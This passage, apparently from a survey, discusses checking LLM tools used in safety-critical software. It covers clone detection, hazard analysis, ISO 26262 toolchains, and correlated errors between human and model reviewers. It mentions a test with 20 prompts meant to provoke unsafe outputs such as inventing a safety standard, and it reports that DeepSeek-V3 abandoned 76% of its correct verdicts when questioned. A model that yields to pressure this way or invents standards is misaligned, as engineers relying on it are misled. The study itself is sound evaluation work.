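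The same questions apply to a clone detector's list of copies. The list may omit a copy, include a function that does a different job, arrive after the team has finished its impact analysis, or be cut short by a length limit. The last two errors have nothing to do with the model's accuracy, so no benchmark would reveal them.

The researchers tested the tool with 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. With 21 principles for good analysis in the prompt, its average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight principles on logging, versions and similar controls made no significant difference. The researchers expected this because single requests don't exercise such controls, so the experiment provides no evidence that the controls prevent harm.

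The team also had LLMs analyse the tool's design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together arrived at all eight control principles, while two GPT-4o models found three. The prompt already contained the principles, so this is weak evidence that the models would have found them unaided. The result for a second tool, a code reviewer, is more convincing because its description never mentioned logging or version control, although the prompt still contained the principles. A model's analysis can also miss hazards that the model is bad at recognising.

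One part of the design could help with omissions in summaries. Ordinary software, not the model, creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. For summaries, static analysis could similarly list every stored value that a function changes, and the model would have to describe each one. If the model left out the safety timer, the omission would be noticed, though the model could still describe the timer wrongly.

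### Proposals for whole toolchains

In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) proposes a set of AI tools that would design car software under ISO 26262, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. The team would classify each tool under the standard and check the results with static analysis and code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run. Slotosch expects that people would rarely have to intervene, but calls the concept "primarily theoretical".

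These checks would catch broken coding rules and untested code but would miss some of the errors described earlier. When the engineer replaced `start_ok` with `reading_ok` in the infusion pump, tests at −5, 10, 50 and 60 covered every line of `reading_ok` and passed, but the pump could still start with an empty syringe.

Thomas and Wagner classify uses of LLMs in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how observable that output is. Wrongly listed clones and missing ones differ in observability, because an engineer can see and reject the first kind but cannot see the second in the output. The question about error detection in ISO 26262 separates them in much the same way.

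Petrovic and Knoll's toolchain turns requirements into car software in small steps. After several of these steps, conventional software checks the result before the next step begins. When LLMs wrote a design model directly in the required file format, at most 20% of the files were valid, even after manual repair. When the LLMs wrote a simpler version and an ordinary program converted it, all the files were valid, but about 7% of the content in GPT-4o's design models was still wrong.

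### When the checker makes the same mistake

The two most common safeguards are review by a person and review by a second model. Both are open to the objection that the reviewer may miss the same errors as the tool:

share missed by both = share the tool misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

In the earlier cost example, a detector that missed 10% of copies and an engineer who missed 5% would together miss 0.5% if their misses were independent. But if the engineer missed 40% of the copies that the detector missed, they would together miss 4%.

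Nobody appears to have measured this overlap between engineers and machine-learning code tools, but there are reasons to expect some. A misleading function name can cause both to make mistakes, and a person who sees the tool's answer first may look mainly at the code it points to, as developers did with GPT-4's code reviews.

Different people also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote a missile-launch decision program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

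Tools and human reviewers do not always miss the same errors, however. When GPT-4o judged the BigCloneBench pairs, it found a logical error that two expert reviewers had overlooked. A team can make shared mistakes less likely by having the engineer search for copies, or write down what a function does, before seeing the tool's output. This prevents the output from influencing the engineer, although the code remains just as hard to understand.

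There is more evidence on using a second model as a check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or basic design. A more accurate second model may therefore make fewer errors but repeat more of the first model's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs also shared errors with a different kind of AI model when both graded work against set criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one model of this other kind.

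*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews on 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. Ten of the pieces were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

Even with that improvement, 43% of the errors still got through. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between models. A review by the weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than one by the original model.

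Studies of code written by LLMs measure more clearly how often errors coincide. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁ × F₂ / T failures, so programs that fail 10 and 20 of 100 tests should share about two. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that programs written by twelve models shared far more failures than this. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

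Ron and colleagues found the same pattern in 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures.

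A second model is worth having, but a team should not multiply the two models' error rates to get a combined rate. It also should not count challenging the first model's answers as a second opinion. When Liang and colleagues questioned DeepSeek-V3's code-clone verdicts in the same conversation, the model changed 76% of them, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 16%.

The strongest reply to the objection is to use a check that works differently from the LLM. A solver shares no training data with an LLM, and a misleading function name doesn't affect the result of a test that runs the code. But this advantage shrinks if the same LLM chooses the test inputs. An LLM that misses the difference between `<` and `<=` may also leave the boundary value, 800, out of its tests.

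### What has been tried in practice

Certified projects have long used human review, static analysis and regression tests. The newer proposals for checking AI tools have had much more limited trials:

| Proposal | Furthest trial reported |
|---|---|
| Running both functions (HyClone) | 751 pairs of Python functions |
| Symbolic execution (Twin-Finder+) | Open-source C and C++ programs |
| Tests generated from comments (Kang and colleagues) | 141 comments on open-source Java methods |
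| Hazard analysis of the tool (Tetteh and colleagues) | Research prototype |
| Toolchain with checks between steps (Petrovic and Knoll) | Emergency braking on a vehicle test bench |
| AI toolchain for ISO 26262 (Slotosch) | None |
| Labels and verification rules (Ji) | None |
| The 60-function acceptance test above | None |

Lin and colleagues rank evidence on four levels, from demonstrations to operational use. The highest level requires long-term use by real users, with records of cost, maintenance and incidents. None of the trials in the table reaches it. The vehicle test bench comes closest to a safety-critical product, but it tested newly generated software, not the maintenance of an old system.
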